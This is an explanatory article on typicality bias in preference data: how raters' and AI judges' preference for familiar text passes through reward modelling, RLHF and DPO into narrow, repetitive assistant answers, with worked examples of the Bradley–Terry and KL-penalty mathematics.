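# Typicality Bias in Human Preference Data and the Pull Toward One Assistant Style

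## What is typicality bias, and how do human ratings shape an assistant?

Typicality bias is people's tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. The term comes from research on chatbots, which developers train partly on people's comparisons of texts. A chat model asked for a joke about coffee in five separate conversations may give the same one each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example and traces the repetition to the taste of human raters. The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared again in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

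Typicality bias is raters' tendency to prefer familiar wording when they pick the better of two answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this bias passes from the ratings into an assistant's answers. Developers fit a scoring model to the raters' picks, so an answer's score depends on familiarity as well as merit, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The bias hardly matters for an arithmetic question, where merit decides. For a joke or a story, hundreds of answers would do, so the candidates are roughly tied on merit and familiarity decides between them. They support the premise with a regression on existing ratings, and they offer a prompt that recovers some of the lost variety. They also conclude that even a perfect scoring model and a perfect training procedure could still narrow a model's answers, because the bias is in the ratings. If so, training on ordinary ratings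 makes it harder for a developer to give an assistant an unusual voice.

### From base model to assistant

Every chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, mostly from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answers in two sentences and stops.

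Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first part of that conversion. Developers give the base model questions with good answers and keep training it to predict text, but now only the text of the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method the field followed, used about 10,000 examples, most written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them from other language models. One company's model can therefore pick up habits from another's at this stage, before raters compare any answers.

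SFT gives a model one answer per question to imitate, while preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt a rater thought was better. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, and an example from the book shows why. A user writes in a panic about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practice a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other says that the situation sounds stressful, suggests a single quick run-through and gives the user permission to rest. The advice is nearly the same and neither reply contains an error, so the rater is mostly choosing a register, meaning a recognizable combination of tone, vocabulary, layout and ways of opening and closing. Training on thousands of such choices helps shape the assistant's voice.

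Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers build a reward model to score answers in their place. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

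### How comparisons become scores

A rater's choice is a yes or a no, while the reward model has to produce a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects the two. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, A should win about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters. If the rewards are equal, A wins half the time, and if A's reward is 3 higher, it wins about 95% of the time.

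Training a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that best explain raters' choices. Suppose two coffee jokes are equally funny, but raters pick the more familiar one 60 times out of 100. The best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The data record only which joke won, not why, so the familiar joke scores 0.41 points higher, just as it would if it had won by being funnier. Collecting more ratings would not correct this, because a million comparisons that split 60 to 40 give the same gap as a hundred, only with more confidence.

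Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

Expected reward is the average score of the answers the model would give. If training maximized that alone, the model would drift toward whatever text the reward model overrates. The other term, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, limits this drift. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, the one from which training started. It is the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers the model now gives. The reference is usually the model produced by SFT, though Zhang and colleagues use the base model in its place.

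The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes a model for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces the two coffee jokes equally often. A model that produces only the familiar one has a KL divergence of about 0.69 from the reference model. With a reward gap of 0.41, dropping the other joke raises the average reward by about 0.2. That gain exceeds the penalty at β = 0.1, which is 0.07, but not the penalty at β = 1, which is 0.69.

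Many developers skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without reinforcement learning. Under the objective above, the trained model's probabilities imply a reward for each answer. Up to a constant that cancels within a pair, this reward equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. DPO puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, so training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. DPO and training with a reward model are both commonly called preference optimization, and either can pass on any taste in the pairs to the assistant.

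Human comparisons are also a smaller part of training than they were in 2022. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores an answer by checking it, such as by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Tülu 3 used RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts in 2024, and reasoning models have since used far more of it. Even so, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek finished training its reasoning model R1 with a stage that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Some newer recipes train separate specialist models and merge them into one assistant; Lambert counts nine behind the Chinese model Kimi K3. Combining so many sources of training makes it hard to attribute any one habit of a finished assistant to its human raters.

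The rater may also be a language model. According to Lambert, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a language model's judgment costs less than a cent. AI judges have known biases. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, lists a preference for longer answers, for the first answer shown, and for output from the judge's own model family. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but low in bias, and AI data are the reverse. The first half of that rule fits poorly with the typicality argument, according to which human raters also share a bias that more data will not average out.

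### Repetition within a model and similarity between models

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its answers on one or a few of the many acceptable ones. (The mode of a distribution is its most likely value.) In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked directly to name a US state answered California 95% of the time and Texas 4.8%, though the other 48 states are equally correct.

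How much repetition is too much depends on what the answers should look like. If a model is supposed to imitate how often people mention each of the fifty states, for example, it would be strange to expect it to name them all equally often. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) therefore defines collapse relative to a target. A model has collapsed when its outputs resemble one another more, on average, than the target texts do. By that standard, fine-tuned models don't always collapse, and some vary too much.

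The coffee joke can illustrate two different things, and discussions of mode collapse often run them together. One is within-model repetition, how alike one model's answers to the same prompt are. The other is cross-model similarity, how alike different models' answers are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, a study of open-ended questions across more than 70 models, measured them separately, under the names intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity. Three imaginary models and a handful of jokes are enough to pull them apart:

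| Behavior of the three models | Two answers from one model match | Answers from two different models match |
|---|---|---|
| Each always tells one joke, a different one for each model | 100% | 0% |
| All pick evenly from the same five jokes | 20% | 20% |
| All always tell the mugging joke | 100% | 100% |

Each model in the top row always tells the same joke, but the joke differs from model to model. In the middle row, each model's jokes are fairly varied, but nobody could tell the three models apart by their jokes. A model can repeat itself without overlapping with any other, but two models cannot match each other more often than the more repetitive one matches itself. Heavy exact overlap between models therefore requires heavy repetition in at least one of them.

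Five identical answers from one model are consistent with both the top row and the bottom one. In a blog post about their work, Zhang, Yu and colleagues also showed Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling the same coffee joke, and called this mode collapse too. Three screenshots are weak evidence, and they concern similarity between models rather than repetition within one. A bias in the ratings would explain why each model narrows toward what its own base model already finds likely. For rival companies' models to settle on the same joke, another condition must also hold, such as their base models favoring similar answers or the companies having trained on one another's output.

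### How researchers measure variety

The most common method compares texts using embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated texts. Zhang and colleagues define diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs of answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended questions. The average similarity among a model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

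That reference point is too easy to beat, because answers to different questions share no topic and will always look far apart. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt. The shared prompt doesn't explain all of it, though, since Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did.

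Word overlap is a cruder measure but easier to interpret. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order. Distinct-N divides the number of different N-word sequences in a text by the total number of N-word sequences, so repeated phrases lower the score. These scores can detect repeated phrases, but not the same idea expressed in different words.

Researchers can also count distinct answers. This is simplest with one-word answers, which *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares across 105 models by exact matching, with a baseline for how much one model's answers vary from run to run. With longer answers, a person or a model has to decide which ones express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors about time, from 15 models, by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers.

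They also report an effective number of ideas, the exponential of the entropy of the shares, because a plain count would hide that lopsidedness. Three equally common ideas have an effective number of 3. Eleven ideas have an effective number of about 1.7 if one makes up 90% of the answers and the other ten make up 1% each. The effective number for the time metaphors was 6.23, but some models had offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86.

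All of these counts can miss register. A model could tell fifty different coffee jokes in the same chirpy voice, ending each with the same two emojis, and still get a perfect score on a count of distinct jokes.

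## Do human raters prefer familiar text?

The argument that ratings narrow an assistant's answers starts from the claim that raters prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues state this strongly in their blog post, writing that annotators consistently choose familiar, conventional text over "equally valid but less typical alternatives". But the alternatives may not be equally valid. Familiar text is often clearer and more accurate, so a rater who picks it may simply be judging well. To show a bias, a study has to find that raters choose familiar answers more often than the answers' merit explains.

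Psychologists have studied people's preference for familiar things since the 1960s, mostly with shapes, faces and invented words. Only a few recent studies have tested for it directly in the ratings that developers use to train models.

### Familiarity and liking

In 1968 the social psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that people come to like a thing simply by encountering it repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. When he gave people 154 pairs of antonyms, they usually preferred the word that was more common in print. But people may write more often about things they like, so Zajonc also controlled the exposure himself. He showed participants unfamiliar items, including nonsense words he presented as Turkish, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. The more often participants had seen a word, the more favorable they guessed its meaning to be. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere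 Exposure Effect*, a teaching summary of this research, liking rises most steeply over the first few exposures.

In *Exposure and Affect*, Bornstein (1989) pooled the experiments of the next twenty years. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking. Psychologists consider that a moderate effect. It appeared with drawings, photographs, music and words, and even with items shown too briefly for participants to notice. In *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, Zajonc, Markus and Wilson found that repetition also improved ratings of items people initially disliked, unless something unpleasant accompanied every showing.

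Unlike Zajonc's participants, raters of chatbot answers have rarely seen the exact text before, but they may have seen a great deal of similar text. Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, tested whether exposure also makes people like similar things they haven't seen. They repeatedly showed people strings of letters built according to a complex set of rules, then asked about new strings. People liked the new strings better when they followed the same rules. Of the exposure experiments, this is the closest to a rater reading another cheerful opening after thousands like it, although an answer, unlike a string of letters, also has merits to judge.

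The usual explanation is processing fluency, or how easily the mind takes something in. Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman argued in 2004 that easy processing feels pleasant and that people attribute that pleasure to the object. Ease also affects judgments of truth. In a 1999 experiment, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or harder to read. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the others true at about the chance rate. Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed many such effects in 2009 and argued that different sources of ease, from clear print to simple wording, influence judgment in much the same way.

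Fluency would also explain why people like typical members of a category. Winkielman and colleagues had participants sort dot patterns into categories and rate how attractive each pattern was. Participants sorted patterns nearer the category's average faster and rated them more attractive, and the speed accounted for much of the attraction. Zhang and colleagues cite the fluency research together with schema congruity theory, which predicts that people examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. If both hold for raters, a conventional answer should seem more accurate as well as more pleasant, which would complicate any attempt to hold accuracy fixed.

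### When familiarity stops helping

*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017), a second large meta-analysis, used 268 curves to estimate how liking changes with exposure. Simply Psychology reports that the relationship was an inverted U, with liking rising to a peak and then declining as exposure increased.

Developers normally have a rater compare two answers to a prompt once, so the ratings leave out most of the irritation that repetition causes. A rater sees the joke about the mugged coffee once and may find it pleasant, while a user who keeps asking for jokes may find it tiresome by the fifth time. Professional raters read a lot of model output, so they may tire of stock phrases sooner than the public does. Which side of the peak they are on is an empirical question that exposure experiments with nonsense words can't answer.

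People also value novelty for its own sake. Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity and aesthetics from the 1950s to the 1970s, held that pleasure is greatest at a moderate level of novelty and complexity. In 2003, Paul Hekkert, Dirk Snelders and Piet van Wieringen asked participants to rate consumer products for typicality, novelty and beauty. Typicality and novelty each made a product more attractive, by about the same amount. But typical products are seldom novel, so each effect looked weaker until the analysis controlled for the other.

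Their result suggests a problem with using a single measure of familiarity. A base model gives a joke higher probability if it is recognizably a good joke, but also if it is one people have heard before, so probability can't separate the two. If raters like recognizably good jokes and dislike ones they've heard, a study that uses probability alone will find only the net effect, which could differ between a dataset of jokes and a dataset of tax questions.

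In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) directly tested how people's ratings of text vary with its probability, though they used an early model. They are a different group from the one behind the typicality argument. They asked 146 crowdworkers to score 100 passages, generated by a language model at widely varying probabilities, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Scores rose with the logarithm of the text's probability until about −58, then fell, a drop the researchers called the likelihood trap.

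In one of their examples, the prompt concerned a company that had changed its phone menu to push callers toward email. A continuation with a log-probability of −229 was gibberish, one at −86 made sense, and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt. So as log-probability increased, ratings rose largely because the text stopped being nonsense, then fell largely because it became repetitive. Less than 0.5% of the model's generated text lay beyond the peak. Modern assistants rarely produce either extreme, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether raters choose the more conventional of two competent answers.

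It does show that probability and ordinary merit are hard to separate over most of the range. The same researchers built a sampler that favored whole passages with high probability but discarded those beyond the peak. The sampler did poorly against standard methods, even though probability had predicted ratings on average.

### The HelpSteer regression

Zhang and colleagues turned the psychological hypothesis into an equation that ratings can test. They model the reward behind raters' choices as

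reward = merit + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise

The base model's probability is a proxy for familiarity because a base model gives common wording a higher probability. The typicality weight α measures how much familiarity adds to an answer's rating when merit is held fixed. Raters care only about merit if α is zero, and also favor typical wording if it is positive. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

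The main test uses HelpSteer, a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia in which people scored each answer separately on several scales. Zhang and colleagues used the correctness score as a proxy for merit and the overall helpfulness score as a proxy for the reward. They then collected 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness score.

The researchers computed probabilities with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM-4.5 Base. For each answer, they averaged the log-probability over its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A sum would mostly reflect length, since every added token makes the whole text less probable. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula, using the difference in average log-probability to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness score. The coefficient on that difference is the estimate of α.

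| Base model | Pairs used | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 |
| GLM-4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 |

Among the matched pairs, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical than its rival has 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness score, so it gets the higher score about 59% of the time. An answer that is one standard deviation less typical gets it about 41% of the time, and the 17 to 19 percentage points that Zhang and colleagues report are the difference between these two cases. Chance is a poor explanation for the result, since the estimates are nearly eight or more times their standard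 errors and two base models from different companies give similar values.

The lower half of the table comes from a second analysis, which uses all 28,283 pairs and adds the difference in correctness as a predictor. Zhang and colleagues describe its effects as slightly smaller. That is true of α, but the odds ratios are larger because they also depend on how much the pairs differ in typicality. The Llama figures imply that the standard deviation of this difference is about 0.6 in the matched pairs and about 1.3 in the full set. Pairs that differ in correctness therefore tend to differ much more in typicality.

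That pattern is a reason for caution about the matched pairs. If responses that visibly differ in correctness usually also differ more in probability, the same may be true of responses that differ in other good qualities.

### What equal correctness leaves out

Two equally correct answers can differ in quality. One may explain the steps in a sensible order while the other makes them hard to find, or only one may answer the question the user meant. HelpSteer's raters scored some of these differences. Besides helpfulness and correctness, they rated coherence (clarity and consistency of expression), complexity and verbosity, but the published regressions include none of these three scores.

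The omission matters because the equation includes only merit, typicality and noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt, with no separate term for clarity. Suppose raters reward clear writing and are indifferent to familiarity, and a base model gives clear writing a higher probability. A regression that measures merit only by correctness would then count the reward for clarity as an effect of typicality, and α would come out positive. The same could happen with length, which raters often favor, if longer answers have a higher average probability per token. This is quite possible, because later tokens have more context behind them.

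The choice of outcome adds to the problem. A regression on which answer scored higher for helpfulness uses information only from pairs in which raters found the answers equally correct but one of them more helpful. Typicality may explain that difference, but so may any of the ordinary reasons for finding an answer helpful, and those reasons are most likely to affect ratings in these pairs.

Correctness scores are also coarse. Two answers that both receive a 3 on a five-point scale can still differ in accuracy, and the more accurate one may also be the more probable. Matching answers on the score removes much, but not all, of the difference in accuracy.

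Fluency research suggests that matching could also hide part of the bias. If typical wording makes a statement seem truer, raters will have scored some conventional answers too highly for correctness. In pairs with equal scores, the typical answer would then tend to be slightly worse than the unusual one. That would make it less likely to win, so the regression would understate α. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and the available figures don't show which error is larger.

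The positive α may also reflect the instructions that raters in a dataset share, rather than their own preferences. If Nvidia's guidelines favored direct and conventionally organized answers, careful raters would have produced a positive α by following them, whatever their own taste. The distinction matters because a developer can rewrite guidelines, but raters would carry a habit of perception from one project to the next. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as a general human tendency, which ratings gathered under one set of instructions can't establish.

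Researchers could easily improve this analysis by adding HelpSteer's other public scores, for coherence, complexity and verbosity, to the regression and checking how much of α remains. Neither such an analysis nor an independent replication appears to have been published. Later work has tended to take the finding as given. For example, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, restates it in one sentence and then addresses a different question.

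An experiment would be even more convincing. Researchers could reword an answer in less expected language, keep its facts and structure the same, and ask people to choose between the two versions. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) comes close to this design with images. It pairs a picture that matches its description with one that is wrong but more typical of its subject, to test whether automatic scoring systems score the typical one higher. As a check, six people judged 900 of these pairs. They were told to consider only which picture matched the description, and they could declare a tie. These pairs separate typicality from correctness by design, whereas the HelpSteer analysis has to separate them afterward with statistics.

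### Agreement across four datasets

HelpSteer is one dataset from one company, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler test on four other datasets. They drew 2,500 pairs of answers from each and counted how often a base model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the other one. Chance would give 50%. They used five base models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

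| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Preferred answer was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI | 58.8–61.7% |

All twenty figures are above 50%, which is good evidence that preferred answers tend to be more probable. The paper's text gives the excess over 50% as 4 to 12 points, but two of the summary results are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above it. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest figure is compatible with no effect.

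GPT-4 chose the more probable answer at least as often as the people who judged the summaries, and about as often as HelpSteer2's raters. This also complicates an explanation based on human psychology, because a language model doesn't have a person's lifetime of repeated exposure. GPT-4 may have learned the human preference for familiar text from the human writing and ratings it was trained on. It may also have been choosing better answers that happened to be more probable.

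This test does not adjust for quality, or even for correctness, because most of the datasets lack separate scores. Raters with no typicality bias could therefore produce figures close to most of those in the table. Suppose they choose the clearer answer 70% of the time, and the clearer answer is the more probable one in 70% of pairs, independently of whether they choose it. The preferred answer will then be the more probable one in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs.

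Length is a concern here too, because the researchers specify an average over tokens for HelpSteer but refer only to a "higher likelihood" for the four datasets. If they used the total likelihood, shorter answers had an advantage unrelated to familiarity. In datasets where raters favor longer answers, that would lower the agreement and make the bias look smaller than it is.

The paper also reports that larger base models match raters' preferences more often. This trend is clearest on the summaries, where Llama 3.1's agreement with raters rises from 54.2% at 8 billion parameters to 56.4% at 70 billion. On HelpSteer2 and Skywork, however, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters has the highest agreement. Even a consistent trend would have two possible explanations, because larger models are better at predicting both which wording is common and which statements are true.

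In an earlier version of the paper, submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, Zhang and colleagues interpreted the same twenty agreement figures differently. They concluded that base models already assign higher probability to the answers people prefer, before any training on preferences. In the later version, they conclude that people prefer the answers to which base models assign higher probability. An agreement rate can't distinguish between these interpretations, since it would be the same in either case. Both could also follow from the fact that good answers are more common than bad ones in the text that base models learn from.

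The HelpSteer regression is the stronger evidence of the two tests because it holds one part of merit fixed. Together, the tests make it likely that raters tend to choose more probable text, by roughly 59 to 41 when the difference in typicality is sizable. The argument depends on how much of this tendency would remain between answers of equal merit, which is still unknown.

### Typicality bias in AI judges

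AI judges' preferences are easier to study than people's. Researchers usually measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low for typical text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared how GPT-4 and human experts scored machine-written summaries of 100 news articles, 16 summaries per article, for coherence, relevance, factual consistency and fluency. The researchers then grouped the summaries by score and measured their perplexity with an earlier OpenAI model.

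| Quality scored | GPT-4: perplexity at scores of 2 and 5 | Experts: perplexity at scores of 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 → 5.34 | 6.80 → 6.36 |
| Relevance | 7.53 → 5.51 | 7.14 → 6.26 |
| Consistency | 7.61 → 6.06 | 7.42 → 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 → 6.01 | 7.71 → 6.39 |

Summaries with high scores had lower perplexity in every row, for the experts as well as for GPT-4. The experts' scores therefore give some independent support to the claim about human raters, though better summaries may simply be more probable. Stureborg and colleagues stress that the tendency is much stronger in GPT-4, and they call it familiarity bias. The difference between GPT-4 and the experts is very large for coherence but almost disappears for fluency, perhaps because fluent writing and probable writing are nearly the same thing, so an expert who judges fluency well will also favor low perplexity.

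Most tellingly, GPT-4 also gave higher scores to summaries of articles that were themselves low in perplexity. The source articles' average perplexity fell from 8.32 for summaries it scored 2 on coherence to 6.51 for those it scored 5. With the experts' scores, the average barely changed, from 7.67 to 7.63. If familiar articles were simply easier to summarize well, the experts should have scored those summaries higher too. This comparison comes closer to isolating a bias than any of the tests of human preference data, and the bias appears in GPT-4's scores but not in the experts'.

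Chatbot conversations show a similar gap between models and people. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They asked language models to judge the same pairs, showing each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for position. For the six judges whose perplexity scores they could compute, they grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given answer in each group.

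Most of the judges clearly favored the answer with lower perplexity. Four of the six, including two versions of the open model Vicuna, favored it more strongly than the human voters did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up. Some of this difference comes from measuring familiarity by each judge's own perplexity, which reflects what is familiar to that judge. People have read other things, so a measure of what is familiar to them might predict their votes better than Vicuna's perplexity does.

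Wataoka and colleagues studied why models favor their own answers. When human voters preferred GPT-4's answer to a rival's, GPT-4 as judge agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the rival's, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Neither answer contained an error, so the disagreement was about style.

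Most of the judges whose perplexity the researchers could compute seemed about as likely to choose a low-perplexity answer from another model as one of their own. Self-preference may therefore be mainly a preference for familiar text, since a model's own text is the most familiar to it. The researchers could not check this for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities.

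Research on AI judges has struggled from the start to separate taste from quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the practice, looked for self-preference but could not confirm or rule it out because the data were limited and the differences small. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may rate its own text higher because the text really is better. Wataoka and colleagues get around this by treating the human vote as the correct answer, so their method measures how far a judge's bias exceeds the voters' bias. If people also favor familiar text, the judge's total bias is larger than the reported figure.

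Perplexity also leaves much of AI judges' preferences unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested the judge M-Prometheus-14B on pairs of answers, some in the same language and some in different languages. The correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

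## How can a small rating bias produce a narrow range of answers?

In the HelpSteer data, the more typical of two equally correct answers got the higher rating about 59% of the time. Chat models can be far more lopsided, giving one joke or naming one state almost every time. Zhang and colleagues connect the two with a short derivation in which preference optimization raises the reference model's probabilities to a power γ, the sharpening exponent. The algebra is correct, but the size of γ in practice is less clear because they estimate typicality per token and then use that estimate in a formula for whole answers.

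### The best model under a KL penalty

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. Training with a KL penalty then maximizes the average, over the model's own answers, of

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* solves this line by line. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, so the best model has the smallest average value of

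log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). The resulting products don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Training can't change Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore π*.

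Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior, and the reward is the evidence that shifts it. They add that without the penalty, maximizing reward collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution.

Z(x) drops out of any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work with this simpler form:

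log( π*(A)/π*(B) ) = log( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) )/β

A small simulation checked the formula with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the two should be equally likely after training at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained model favored the answer that was likelier under the reference model at β = 0.15 and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

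### How typicality becomes an exponent

In this notation, Zhang and colleagues' reward equation, with ε(x) for the noise, is

r(x,y) = merit(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Dividing by β and taking the exponential splits this into three factors:

exp( r/β ) = exp( merit/β ) · π_ref(y|x)^(α/β) · exp( ε(x)/β )

The last factor is the same for every answer to the prompt. It appears in each product and also in their sum Z(x), so it cancels. If raters score everything about coffee generously, for example, that doesn't favor one coffee joke over another. The remaining factors multiply the reference probability that was already in the formula, and the two powers of π_ref combine:

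π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( merit(x,y)/β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the reference model is the prior, and training counts it more than once. Its probabilities enter through the KL penalty and again through the reward, because raters prefer typical text. If α equals β, the prior counts exactly twice.

A weaker penalty gives a larger exponent because typical answers earn extra reward. The penalty holds the model near the reference, so when it is weaker, training shifts more probability toward the answers that were already most likely under the reference model.

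Any exponent above 1 reduces variety, unless the answers were all equally likely. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) proves this for language models. As the exponent rises, entropy falls at a rate equal to the exponent times the variance of the answers' log-probabilities. The same small exponent can therefore reduce variety a little when the answers have similar probabilities and a lot when their probabilities differ widely.

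### Three equally good jokes

Suppose the reference model produces joke A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that all three are equally funny. The merit factor is then the same for each and cancels. With γ = 2, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones, which are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total of 0.38 gives about 66%, 24% and 11%.

Zhang and colleagues used Llama to estimate α at 0.57, and the default β in *Direct Preference Optimization* is 0.1. With these values, γ is 6.7 and the jokes' shares become 96.6%, 3.2% and 0.2%. Someone who asked five times would have about an 84% chance of hearing joke A every time, compared with 3% for the reference model.

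The bias behind this is small. With α = 0.57, joke A's typicality gives it a reward 0.29 higher than B's, which corresponds to raters choosing it 57% of the time. Dividing that gap by a β of 0.1 gives 2.9, and exponentiating gives a factor of about 18. This raises the odds of A over B from 5:3 in the reference model to about 31:1.

The KL penalty alone would not narrow the range of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities, whatever the value of β. Without a typicality bias, the three jokes would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%.

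Ties in merit matter because the same exponential also amplifies differences in merit. Suppose the correct answer to a sum has a merit 3 points higher than a wrong one, enough to win 95% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the correct answer's relative probability by about ten trillion. If the wrong answer were twice as typical, an exponent of 6.7 would offset this by a factor of only about 100.

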